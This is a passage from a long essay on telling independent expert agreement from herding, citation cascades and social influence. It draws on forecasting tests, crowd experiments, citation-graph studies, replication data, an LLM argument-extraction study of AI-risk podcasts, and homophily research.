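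The evidence from timing is inconclusive. Schaefer argued that the new catalogues appeared too early to explain a change around 2002, but de Grijs and colleagues think the first papers using OGLE II could reasonably have taken up to two years to appear. They concede that they cannot rule out some bias towards the accepted value. The catalogues and this bias may both have contributed, since an astronomer can choose a popular catalogue partly because it gives the expected answer.

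The accepted value was probably right in any case. In 2013, a team measured eight pairs of stars that eclipse each other, a largely geometric method, and got 18.493 with an uncertainty of about 2 per cent. (Schaefer suspected a bandwagon there as well.)

The test can also miss conformity. De Grijs and colleagues note that before about 2002 the published distances fell into two camps, near 18.3 and 18.6, which they regard as a typical case of publication bias. Someone looking only at the overall spread would have seen plenty of disagreement and no reason to suspect conformity.

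Schaefer treated exaggerated error bars as an alternative explanation to the bandwagon, but thought it unlikely that most teams had suddenly begun to overstate their errors by a factor of two. However, in the model in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2022), experts who herd both report estimates that are too similar and overstate their uncertainty. If astronomers behave this way, the two explanations overlap.

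The test works better for opinion polls than for astronomy, because anyone can calculate the minimum spread that chance should produce. If a party has 40 per cent support, polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people each have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so about a third of honest polls should miss the true figure by more than that. The chance that ten independent polls all fall within 1.5 points of the true figure is only about 2 per cent. A run of near-identical results therefore suggests that some pollsters have herded, either by withholding odd results or by adjusting them until they look normal.

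Polls can agree more closely than simple random sampling would predict even if no pollster looks at a rival's figures. Many pollsters adjust their samples to match how people voted at the last election, which steadies the results and can bring them closer together. As with the star catalogues, an investigator has to know how each pollster produced its numbers. The election result soon shows whether the polls shared an error, but not whether copying caused it.

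### Do forecasters lean towards the consensus?

Companies eventually report the earnings that financial analysts predict, which allows a test of independence that doesn't rely on the spread of the forecasts. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati designed such a test in *Who herds?* (2006). If an analyst honestly reports the median of her beliefs, her forecast should turn out too high half the time and too low half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus of earlier forecasts.

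Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share, and an analyst's own information makes $1.20 her honest forecast. If she herds, she might publish $1.10. That is still above the consensus, but actual earnings will exceed her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes $1.30, earnings will fall short of her forecast more than half the time.

Let F be the forecast, C the consensus when the analyst made it, and A the actual earnings. The statistic is the average of two conditional probabilities:

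S = ½ × [P(F > A, given F > C) + P(F < A, given F < C)]

One test for herding measures how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and forecasts below it turn out too low. A value of 0.5 means no bias, a lower value means herding, and a higher value means that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus, which economists call anti-herding.

Averaging the two probabilities protects the test from shocks that affect all the forecasts. If an unexpected recession lowers all earnings, forecasts above the consensus might be too high 70 per cent of the time and those below it too low only 30 per cent of the time, but the average is still 0.5. Bernhardt and colleagues also designed the test to cope with analysts who share information, which is the problem in the Magellanic case. An honest analyst's forecast is as likely to be too high as too low given everything she knows,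 even if her colleagues know most of it too.

They found that analysts exaggerate their differences, the opposite of what one would expect if reputational herding, in which people agree in order to look competent, dominated the profession. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the test to forecasts of housing starts in Canada, Japan and the United States. They found no herding and clear signs of this exaggeration, known as anti-herding, which was associated with less accurate forecasts in Canada and the United States. Clements (2015), in *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?*, found the same tendency in forecasts of American growth and inflation, except at the shortest horizon, where forecasters tended to herd.

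S can differ from 0.5 even if forecasters ignore each other. In other work, Clements finds that in a model of such forecasters, the results of herding tests depend on how much of the difference between forecasts comes from private information and how much from noise. Suppose an analyst's forecast includes random error that she fails to allow for. When her forecast is well above the consensus, the error is probably part of the reason, so the forecast will tend to be too high. S then exceeds 0.5 even though she never meant to stand out. Anti-herding may therefore reflect overconfidence in one's own information as much as strategy.

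*Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, by contrast, finds strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. It uses mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment, because a merger may reduce the number of analysts covering a company for reasons unrelated to that company. In the model behind the test, adding forecasters brings forecasts closer together if analysts want their forecasts to be similar, and spreads them out if analysts want them to differ.

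Analysts may be drawn towards each other's estimates and still overrate their own information so much that their estimates end up too far apart. S measures only the net result, so a value above 0.5 does not show that a profession is free of pressure to conform. It also does not show that its members' errors are independent, since honest analysts with the same data will still err in the same direction.

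The test also needs many dated forecasts of outcomes that soon become known. Most scientific claims don't provide these.

### When people see each other's estimates

Experiments can record what each person thought before seeing anyone else's answer, which published estimates leave out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 Zurich students into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy, with no reward for agreeing. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

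In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, seeing others' answers greatly narrowed the spread of students' estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. (The researchers averaged the logarithms of the answers because a few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average. They attribute the slight fall in error partly to a quirk of their questions.) The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident. A government that consulted such a group would see confident people agreeing closely, but the truth might lie outside the range they gave.

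An identity that Lorenz and colleagues themselves use makes their result look less bleak:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

If the variance falls and the error of the group's average stays the same, the individuals' average error must have fallen. So the typical student learned something from the others. A randomly chosen student's answer would be more accurate, on average, after the exchange, but the average of all 12 answers barely improved.

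In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the average estimate can also improve, depending on who sees whom. They arranged people in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants answered once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to. In one arrangement, everyone had four links. In the other, one central person was linked to all the rest, who saw only that person's answer.

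When everyone had the same number of links, the spread fell from 0.96 to 0.55 (in standard deviations of the first answers), and the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62. The error fell in 12 of 13 trials, but barely changed in control groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. This is probably because less accurate people revised more than accurate people whose answers were just as far from the ones they saw, which moved the average towards the more accurate answers.

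With one central person, the result depended on that person's first answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Choosing a better person for the centre would not have prevented this, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next. Expertise probably carries over from one question to the next more in real fields than in guesses about jars of sweets, so a central expert may deserve some of her influence.

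In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how the initial estimates were distributed. Equal links may therefore help on one question and not on another.

The spread of estimates is still an unreliable guide to accuracy. Even in the equal networks that Becker and colleagues studied, where influence helped, the spread shrank by 43 per cent but the error by only 11 per cent. Before the exchange, the group's average error was smaller than the standard deviation of its members' answers; afterwards it was larger. The group had become more accurate, but an outsider who judged its reliability by how closely its members agreed would have trusted it too much.

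## Tracing whether arguments and citations lead back to the same source

Most scientific claims are not numerical estimates, so nobody can test them by looking at spreads and errors. But scientists publish reasons for their claims and cite the work they rely on, so an outsider can follow those citations back and count how many separate bodies of data they lead to.

### From ten papers to two datasets

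A citation graph shows each paper and dataset as a point, with an arrow from each paper to whatever it relies on. A path is a chain of arrows. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a food additive is harmless. One study fed the additive to rats, and another followed factory workers who handled it.

| Paper | What it relies on | Paths to the rat data | Paths to the worker data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports the rat study | 1 | 0 |
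| 2 | Reports the worker study | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Reanalyses the rat data | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Reviews papers 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Reviews papers 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Cites paper 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Cites papers 4 and 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | Cites paper 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | Cites paper 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | Cites papers 7 and 9 | 6 | 1 |

Each paper's count is the sum of the counts for the papers it cites. All 27 paths end at one of two datasets. Suppose each dataset is three times as likely to look the way it does if the additive is harmless as if it is harmful. Starting from even odds, the two datasets justify odds of 9 to 1 that the additive is harmless. Treating the ten papers as separate pieces of evidence would give odds of 59,049 to 1.

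Counting datasets can still overstate how well supported a paper is. Paper 8 draws on both datasets, but only through paper 5, so if paper 5 misreported them, paper 8 would have no sound support. A stricter method counts how many paths to data a paper has that share no other paper or dataset. Paper 8 has one, while paper 10 has two, because it can reach the worker data through papers 7, 5 and 2, and the rat data through papers 9, 6, 4 and 1. This count always equals the smallest number of other papers or datasets whose removal would cut the paper off from all its data (Menger's theorem in graph theory).

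Arguments need different treatment because each usually depends on several premises together. A toxicologist might argue that the additive is safe because rats tolerate it and human bodies process it as rats' bodies do. If either premise is false, her argument fails. An investigator therefore counts complete arguments that share no premise. If both studies used the same unreliable chemical test to measure the additive, the ten papers contain only one independent argument. Almost any two studies share some premise, such as basic statistics, so the count depends on which premises the investigator thinks are open to doubt. Like the effective number of judgments, this count shows how little evidence may support widespread agreement.

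Tracing citations to their source is slow, partly because scientists cite whole papers and leave readers to find the relevant claim. *Micropublications* proposes a data format that would let authors cite individual claims, so readers could follow each one to its data and methods.

### How a claim gained authority without much data

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced by hand a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them. He labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked the work for 17 per cent of the papers. The network contained 220,553 supportive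 paths, counting every chain of one or more citations.

Four papers with original data supported the claim, but all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

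Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, so the laboratory's prestige alone does not explain which papers authors cited. The laboratory had found some of the molecules in other muscle diseases too, which made them a less likely cause of this one.

Greenberg sorted the distortions he found into three groups: citation bias, amplification and invention. The last five rows of the table are all forms of invention.

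| Distortion | What authors do | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The six critical papers received 6 per cent of the citations |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers that have no data on it | Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all paths |
| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited as confirmation a study that found none of the protein in three of five patients |
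| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it | A suggestion that the protein "may represent early changes" became a statement that it comes first |
| Dead-end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | Nine of the 37 citations for the protein appearing early |
| Back-door invention | Present conference abstracts as full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |
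| Title invention | Announce results in a title that the paper does not report | A separate note to the study describes a case |

Amplification explains the huge number of paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold but supportive paths grew 777-fold, because each new paper that cites a review inherits all the review's paths. Critical citations had produced only 28 paths by 2007. Greenberg also simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim acknowledged the critical findings. In that network, the kind of algorithm that search engines use to rank web pages placed five of the six critical papers among the authorities.

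Greenberg suggests that the belief may be an information cascade. Many authors may never have heard of the critical data, since no review mentioned them. But scientists also had a financial reason to repeat the claim, because funders want a strong hypothesis based on the published literature. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that discussed the claim and found citation bias or invention in eight. The citation graph looks the same whether authors trusted the reviews or wanted funding. Greenberg also studied only one claim, which he chose for its importance to patients, so the graph can't show how common such cases are.

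Later work shows that the problem extends beyond medicine. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) used 3,693 documents to trace the familiar figures that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 per cent of freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. About 80 per cent of citation paths for the crop figure and about 60 per cent for the water figure ended in documents with no supporting data. At least six authors cited a United Nations report for the 40 per cent figure, but the report does not contain it.

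A poorly supported number can still be correct. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from all the datasets they could find, the share of water ranged from 45 to 90 per cent. So 70 per cent is still possible, but people had been far more certain of it than the data justified.

### How much do earlier papers sway later ones?

Citations show which papers scientists say they used, but an earlier paper can also affect how a scientist interprets her own experiment without her noticing. In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) tried to measure this effect using GeneWays, a program that extracts statements about molecules from journal articles. Ganguli's *Microparadigms in cell biology?* gives the size of the dataset as 1.5 million statements from 150,000 articles.

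For each pair of molecules, Rzhetsky and colleagues put the statements in date order. They coded a statement as 1 if it reported an interaction and 0 if it denied one. Neighbouring statements almost always matched, with a correlation of 0.99. But they could match because experiments are accurate, because scientists repeat old statements without testing them, or because earlier papers sway the interpretation of new results. To separate these causes, the researchers built a model of how each new statement comes about:

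1. Two molecules either usually interact or usually don't, with occasional exceptions.
2. A scientist either repeats an earlier statement or runs a new experiment. The first statement in a chain always comes from an experiment.
3. The experiment may give a false positive or a false negative. If the result is negative, the scientist may discard it.
4. The scientist interprets her result in the light of earlier papers. Her own result has a weight of 1, and each earlier statement has a weight called its momentum, which can differ between majority and minority statements.

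They then estimated which values best explained the chains. Momentum was above zero but below 0.1, so scientists gave their own result at least ten times the weight of any single published one. People in the urn experiments also favoured their own evidence. But with a momentum of 0.05, 20 earlier papers that agree would together count for as much as the scientist's own experiment. Statements in the majority had more momentum than those in the minority. According to the model, chains would be more likely to end in the right answer if scientists gave earlier papers less weight than they do.

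The model could not show how often the published statements were true. About 95 per cent of them were positive, and two explanations fitted almost equally well: either experiments are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time and most of the proposed interactions are real, or experiments are wrong more than 90 per cent of the time and most of the interactions don't exist. These are nearly mirror images, since swapping "true" and "false" throughout would leave the published statements unchanged. The text of the papers can't rule out the second explanation, though it is hard to believe that laboratories get the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Settling the question requires checking the claims against measurements that the literature did not influence.

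### Do claims from independent teams hold up better?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) later found a way to do this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug or other chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed human cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the genes responded. They counted a claim as replicated if the gene responded in the direction that the papers reported. Since a guess would be right about half the time, they measured how far each group's replication rate exceeded chance.

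The analysis focused on the 41 per cent of effects that held up across different cells, doses and durations. Among these, claims from a single paper replicated about 60 per cent of the time, which was 19.0 per cent better than chance. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers each, beat chance by 45.5 per cent, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 21.8 to 74.2 per cent. If chance is about 50 per cent for these claims too, they replicated roughly 73 per cent of the time. Agreement among papers was therefore, on average, evidence that a claim was true.

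How strongly agreement among papers supported a claim depended on who had written them. For each pair of papers on a claim, Danchev and colleagues divided the number of shared authors by the total number of different authors. If two papers have four authors each and share two of them, the overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or a third. A claim's independence score is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs. They calculated similar scores for shared methods and shared references. They also measured centralization, which is high when a few people write most of the papers on a claim.

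This part of the study used 2,493 claims that more than one paper supported. The odds of replication were higher for claims with the highest independence score than for those with the lowest, by a factor of about 6.3 for both authors and methods, considered separately, and 5.5 for references. The odds were nearly two-thirds lower for claims from the most centralized community than for those from the least centralized. A widely supported claim that only a centralized community had studied was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Papers with authors in common agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for papers without.

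When the researchers put all the measures into one model, centralization and the number of supporting papers accounted for most of the effects of the other measures. People who work together also tend to use the same methods and read the same papers, so the study can't show which kind of overlap causes the harm.

Danchev and colleagues concluded that policies to decentralize research would make findings more reliable. In *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this follows, because outside laboratories may prefer to work on effects that generalize well, in which case claims about those effects would have replicated anyway.

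Gelman published replies from two of the researchers. Evans thought it more likely that laboratories refuse to publish results that contradict their own earlier work than that outsiders know in advance which claims are right. Danchev argued that if close-knit groups were left with the unreliable effects, their papers should often conflict. But the papers almost always agreed, even though their claims replicated less often. He accepted that the study had found an association and not a cause.

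Danchev's reply is good evidence that something suppresses disagreement within close-knit groups. It doesn't show that breaking up those groups would help, because researchers outside them who fail to confirm a claim may not publish either. The claims with many independent supporters may therefore be the ones that outside researchers were able to confirm. A funder deciding how to organise research needs to know which explanation is right, but someone outside the field who is deciding whether to believe a claim doesn't, because independent support is a good sign either way.

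In a follow-up study, *Detecting signal from science*, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020) used two text-mining programs to collect claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another, and again compared them with L1000. Given a correct claim and an incorrect one, their model ranked the correct one higher 77 per cent of the time with one program's data and 74 per cent with the other's. Claims were more likely to be right if more separate communities had studied them, and less likely if one community dominated or if the papers shared authors, institutions and references. The best single predictor, though, was how many related claims surrounded the one in question, perhaps because neighbouring results helped researchers find the right answer.

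Belikov and colleagues found that the prestige of journals and institutions did not predict which claims were right. Danchev and colleagues had earlier found that claims in more prominent journals replicated somewhat more often, so the evidence on journals is mixed. The follow-up by Belikov and colleagues is not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier study. Two of its three authors worked on both studies, which gives the pair an independence score of 0.5, and both studies rely on the same robot experiments.

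### Extracting arguments about AI risk from podcasts

People often argue about whether AI could destroy humanity in conversation, where they seldom cite anything, so an investigator has to find the premises in what they said. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used large language models to automate this for the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show that has featured many prominent AI researchers and executives. A September 2026 revision of the paper covers nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes and three debates about extinction, jobs and human relationships.

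Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compares their answers and makes the final decision. The pipeline works as follows:

1. The models summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. A premise can be a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgment or a definition. The models also add premises that the guest left unsaid but would need for the argument to make sense.
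3. They pair each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic and ask whether one person could hold both. If not, the pair disagrees.
4. They find the premises that clash, then ask which clashes would disappear if the two people settled another one. Those that would remain are the roots of the disagreement.

For example, the models compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. They found seven disagreements, three of which were root disagreements. The two men disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

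To check the extraction, two doctoral students identified the arguments in 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. With the November 2025 output, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and both had found arguments that the models missed. With the June 2026 output, both fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments, and neither found anything invented. This is reassuring about how the models extract arguments from the summaries, but the models had also written those summaries, so the students could not have noticed anything the summaries left out. The students saw the same 30 summaries both times and did not check how the models identified clashes and roots.

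In the extinction debate, the pipeline found 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions. Truong and colleagues compared the roots of these disagreements with the pattern expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
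| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The two sides disagreed mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about current facts or what would be good. Forecasts mattered even more in the jobs debate, where they made up 47.8 per cent of roots. In the smaller debate about relationships, people also seemed to disagree about what counts as a real human connection, but that result was not statistically significant.

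The pipeline compares people who disagree, so it doesn't measure whether people who agree reached their views independently. For example, it found that 12 guests had argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. They may have worked this out separately, or they may all have read the same book.

To tell the difference, a researcher would first have to match premises between guests on the same side. The pipeline already does part of this when it groups arguments by causal explanation. The harder task would be using each guest's earlier writing, reading or an interview to find out where and when they got each premise. The researcher could then add these sources and dates to the graph and count the arguments that share neither a premise nor a source. She would also need the original transcripts, because the summaries may omit distinctive phrases and examples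 that show who borrowed from whom, and a less selective sample, because one host chose all the guests and asked all the questions.

### When the reasons come after the conclusion

Even a complete graph would contain only the reasons people give. A toxicologist may believe that an additive is harmless because her supervisor does, then look up six studies to cite when she writes her own paper. Her citations would lead to six independent datasets, although none of them shaped her view. Her colleague may have spent years analysing the worker data but cite only a well-known review because referees expect it, so on the graph he would look like the one following others.

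Truong and colleagues assume that the podcast guests were trying to be coherent, but not that they were sincere. Their pipeline may make the guests' views look better reasoned than they were, because it supplied the 42.5 per cent of value premises that it classed as unstated. Some guests no doubt had the missing premise in mind, but others may have had no such reason.

Whether experts found their reasons before or after adopting a view doesn't affect how strong the field's published case is. Ten papers that reduce to two datasets provide only two datasets' worth of evidence, whatever persuaded their authors. But the order matters for judging whether the experts would change their minds. If all six studies she cites turned out to be wrong, the toxicologist who followed her supervisor might simply find others.

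## Whether experts who know each other agree because of influence

If a toxicologist believes an additive is harmless because her supervisor does, her citations may not show it. But researchers can often find out who knows whom. If experts pick up views from one another, those who are close together in a network of co-authors, colleagues or friends should agree more often than those who are far apart. Researchers with the right data can easily measure this clustering, but it is very hard to interpret.

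### Measuring whether beliefs cluster

A researcher first maps the experts as a network, drawing a line between any two who share a tie, such as a joint paper, an employer or a friendship. The distance between two experts is the smallest number of lines that connects them, so co-authors are at distance 1 and co-authors of co-authors at distance 2. For each distance, she calculates how much more often experts doubt the additive's safety when someone at that distance doubts it than when that person does not. To see whether chance could explain the difference, she keeps the network fixed, shuffles the beliefs among the experts thousands of times, and recalculates the difference each time. *Social Contagion Theory* (Christakis and Fowler, 2011) describes using this test on traits such as obesity and reports that clustering often extended to friends of friends of friends.

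The calculation needs the beliefs of both people in a tie. If 30 per cent of experts answer a survey, and answering is unrelated to whom they know, the researcher has both beliefs for only 9 per cent of ties. Ordinary surveys are even less suitable because, as *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* points out, a national survey may ask people how many contacts they have but doesn't survey those contacts. Co-authorship is public, but if a researcher infers beliefs from published papers, co-authors will appear to agree partly because they signed the same paper.

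Christakis and Fowler list three explanations for clustering, apart from chance: influence; shared surroundings, such as a laboratory where everyone sees the same data; and homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties with each other. Scientists show homophily too. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) reports that white, East Asian and Indian computer scientists each wrote papers with members of their own group more often than random mixing would produce. Some datasets record race, but few record the traits that matter most for scientific beliefs, such as temperament or distrust of industry.

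### How a hidden trait imitates influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that if a hidden trait affects both whom people know and what they believe, observation alone cannot separate homophily from influence without strong further assumptions. Suppose Ann and Ben are toxicologists who write papers together, and the hidden trait is how cautious each of them is by temperament. The proof follows a chain of clues:

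1. Ben's view last year is a clue to his temperament, because temperament affects what people believe.
2. Ben's temperament is a clue to Ann's, because they are co-authors and similar people tend to work together.
3. Ann's temperament is a clue to what she believes this year.

Ben's earlier view therefore predicts Ann's later one, even if they have never discussed the additive. The path runs as follows:

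Ben's earlier view ← Ben's temperament → their tie ← Ann's temperament → Ann's later view

Two people's temperaments both help cause the tie between them. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider. If a researcher picked two toxicologists at random, she could not predict one's temperament from the other's, so the path between their temperaments would be closed. The path opens when she looks only at people who have ties to each other, which is what anyone studying influence between colleagues wants to do.

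A numerical example shows how convincing the result can look. Suppose toxicologists don't influence each other, and half of them are cautious. In any year, a cautious one has an 80 per cent chance of doubting the additive and a relaxed one has a 20 per cent chance, whatever they or their colleagues thought the year before. In 80 per cent of ties, both people have the same temperament. Now consider only the cases where Ann had no doubts in 2024.

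| Ben's view in 2024 | Chance that Ann is cautious | Chance that Ann doubts in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts the additive | 35% | 41% |
| Does not doubt it | 11% | 26% |

With her own earlier view held constant, Ann is 55 per cent more likely to start doubting if Ben already had doubts, even though he has no influence on her.

Shalizi and Thomas show that the path stays open even if the researcher also controls for other measured traits, lets ties change over time, adds a third person or assumes that all relationships between variables are linear. She can close it by measuring every part of the hidden trait that affects beliefs, or every part that affects ties. She needs knowledge of toxicologists to judge whether she has done this, because she can't determine it with current statistical methods.

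Shalizi and Thomas also simulated networks of 400 people, each with a hidden trait between 0 and 1. People with similar traits were more likely to be acquainted, and each person named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for those near the middle of the range. Each person's outcome depended only on their own trait and grew faster if the trait was high. The researchers then estimated the effect of the named friend's earlier outcome on a person's own. The true effect was zero, but the estimate was negative in 4,010 of 5,000 runs, as if people were moving away from their friends. An unbiased method would give a negative number about half the time. A hidden trait can therefore make influence appear where there is none, in either direction.

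The opposite mistake, taking influence for the effect of a shared trait, is also possible. In another of their simulations, people mostly knew others with the same visible trait and copied their acquaintances' choices at random. The trait itself had no effect on choices. After 3,000 steps, trait and choice were clearly associated, though in one run the association had reversed direction before then. Toxicologists in industry and in universities could come to hold different views in the same way if each group talked mostly among itself. A survey would then seem to show that employers shape beliefs, even though the difference came only from copying.

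### The reflection problem

Many surveys record which laboratory an expert works in, but not whom she talks to. As Shalizi and Thomas explain, the economist Charles Manski showed in 1993 that, without strong assumptions, researchers generally can't tell from this kind of data how much a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of their group. Economists call this the reflection problem, because a person and their reflection move together, and someone who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell which is moving the other.

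Suppose toxicologists rate their confidence that the additive is harmless from 0 to 100, and that those who have worked in industry for longer are more confident. Here are two accounts of how they reach their ratings:

- Surroundings: confidence = 20 + own years in industry + 3 × the laboratory's average years in industry
- Influence: confidence = 5 + own years in industry + 0.75 × the laboratory's average confidence

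On the first account, colleagues' opinions have no effect, and perhaps laboratories full of industry veterans receive more company data. On the second, people move strongly towards what their colleagues think. In a laboratory that averages 5 years in industry, both accounts give an average confidence of 40 and a rating of 45 for a member with 10 years. They also match for every other person and laboratory, because on either account a laboratory's average confidence is always 20 plus 4 times its average years. Surveying more laboratories therefore won't show which account is right.

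### The dispute over contagious obesity

The best-known dispute over these problems concerns body weight. In *The spread of obesity in a large social network over 32 years* (2007), Christakis and Fowler used records on 12,067 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study in Massachusetts. A person's chance of becoming obese in a given period was 57 per cent higher if a friend became obese in the same period, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 6 to 123 per cent. The increase was 40 per cent for siblings and 37 per cent for spouses, and there was no such effect between neighbours. For pairs who each named the other as a close friend, the increase was 171 per cent, according to TIME's *Obesity Is Contagious, Study Finds*.

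Russell Lyons's critique *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine* (2010) describes the statistical model as predicting a person's obesity at one medical exam from their own obesity at the previous exam and a friend's obesity at both. This is close to the comparison between Ann and Ben, so a hidden trait could produce the same result.

Christakis and Fowler tried to separate influence from shared surroundings by looking at who named whom as a friend. If Mark names John but John doesn't name Mark, John should influence Mark more than Mark influences John, whereas shared surroundings should affect both equally. *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008) tested this on Add Health, a survey that followed American adolescents. When a named friend's body-mass index was one point higher, that of the person who named them was 0.033 points higher (p = 0.02).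 In the reverse direction, the difference was only 0.002 points (p = 0.90).

Shalizi and Thomas designed their 400-person simulation partly to test this argument. In about 77 per cent of runs, the two directions differed in the same way, although no one in the simulation influenced anyone else. This can happen if the people who get named differ in the hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait's effect isn't linear. Both conditions are plausible among experts, since students name famous professors more often than professors name students.

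Christakis and Fowler also found that the link between friends was no weaker when they lived hundreds of miles apart. This is good evidence against local surroundings as the cause, but not against homophily, because people can keep similar friends at any distance.

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, also challenged the method, using a placebo test that applied it to outcomes friends should hardly be able to pass on. Their data covered 4,300 to 5,400 adolescents in Add Health. In their estimates, having a friend with acne multiplied a person's odds of acne by 1.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 2.89), and having a friend with headaches multiplied the odds of headaches by 1.47 (0.93 to 2.33). Each extra inch in a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in one's own. When they adjusted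 for the adolescents' surroundings, all three effects became smaller and statistically insignificant.

Christakis and Fowler correctly replied that the results for acne and headaches were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level even before the adjustment. They added that the outcomes might actually spread a little. Adolescents reported their own symptoms, and a friend's complaints could make them readier to do so. Friends might also share treatments, or habits such as smoking that affect growth. This defence is reasonable for headaches but much less convincing for height, where the interval was far from zero. The placebo test shows that the method can find influence where there is probably little or none, though it doesn't show that obesity fails to spread. Shalizi writes in his online notebook, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, that he is convinced social influence happens,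 and equally convinced that most studies of it provide no information.

A study of experts could include its own placebo test. The researcher might ask toxicologists what they believed about some other controversy before they met their present colleagues. If her method "detects" those colleagues' influence on the earlier beliefs, it is picking up something other than influence. Shalizi and Thomas mention a related idea from Felix Elwert and Christakis, who added a third person with the same kind of tie but no opportunity to influence. An expert's future co-authors might fill this role. If Ann agrees more with her present co-authors than with the people she will write with in three years, influence could explain the difference, provided she chose both groups for the same reasons.

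### Matching experts and following them over time

Another remedy is to compare people who are alike in everything the researcher can measure, except that one has a colleague who already holds the view and the other doesn't. Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan did this in 2009 to study how a new online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. They matched people by using 46 characteristics to estimate how likely each was to have a friend who had already adopted the service. According to *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, they could attribute at least half of the adoptions they observed to homophily.

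The rest may not all be influence. As Shalizi and Thomas stress, matching removes only the similarity that the researcher has measured, so the estimate of influence still includes any similarity she missed. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier choices in an online network. When they matched people on those preferences too, the estimated role of influence fell by significantly more than when they matched only on the earlier choices and other visible characteristics. Influence estimates from matching are therefore best read as upper limits, at least when the hidden similarity pushes friends towards the same choice. For experts, a researcher could match on doctoral supervisor, methods and positions in past disputes, but few fields have close to 46 useful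 variables on each member.

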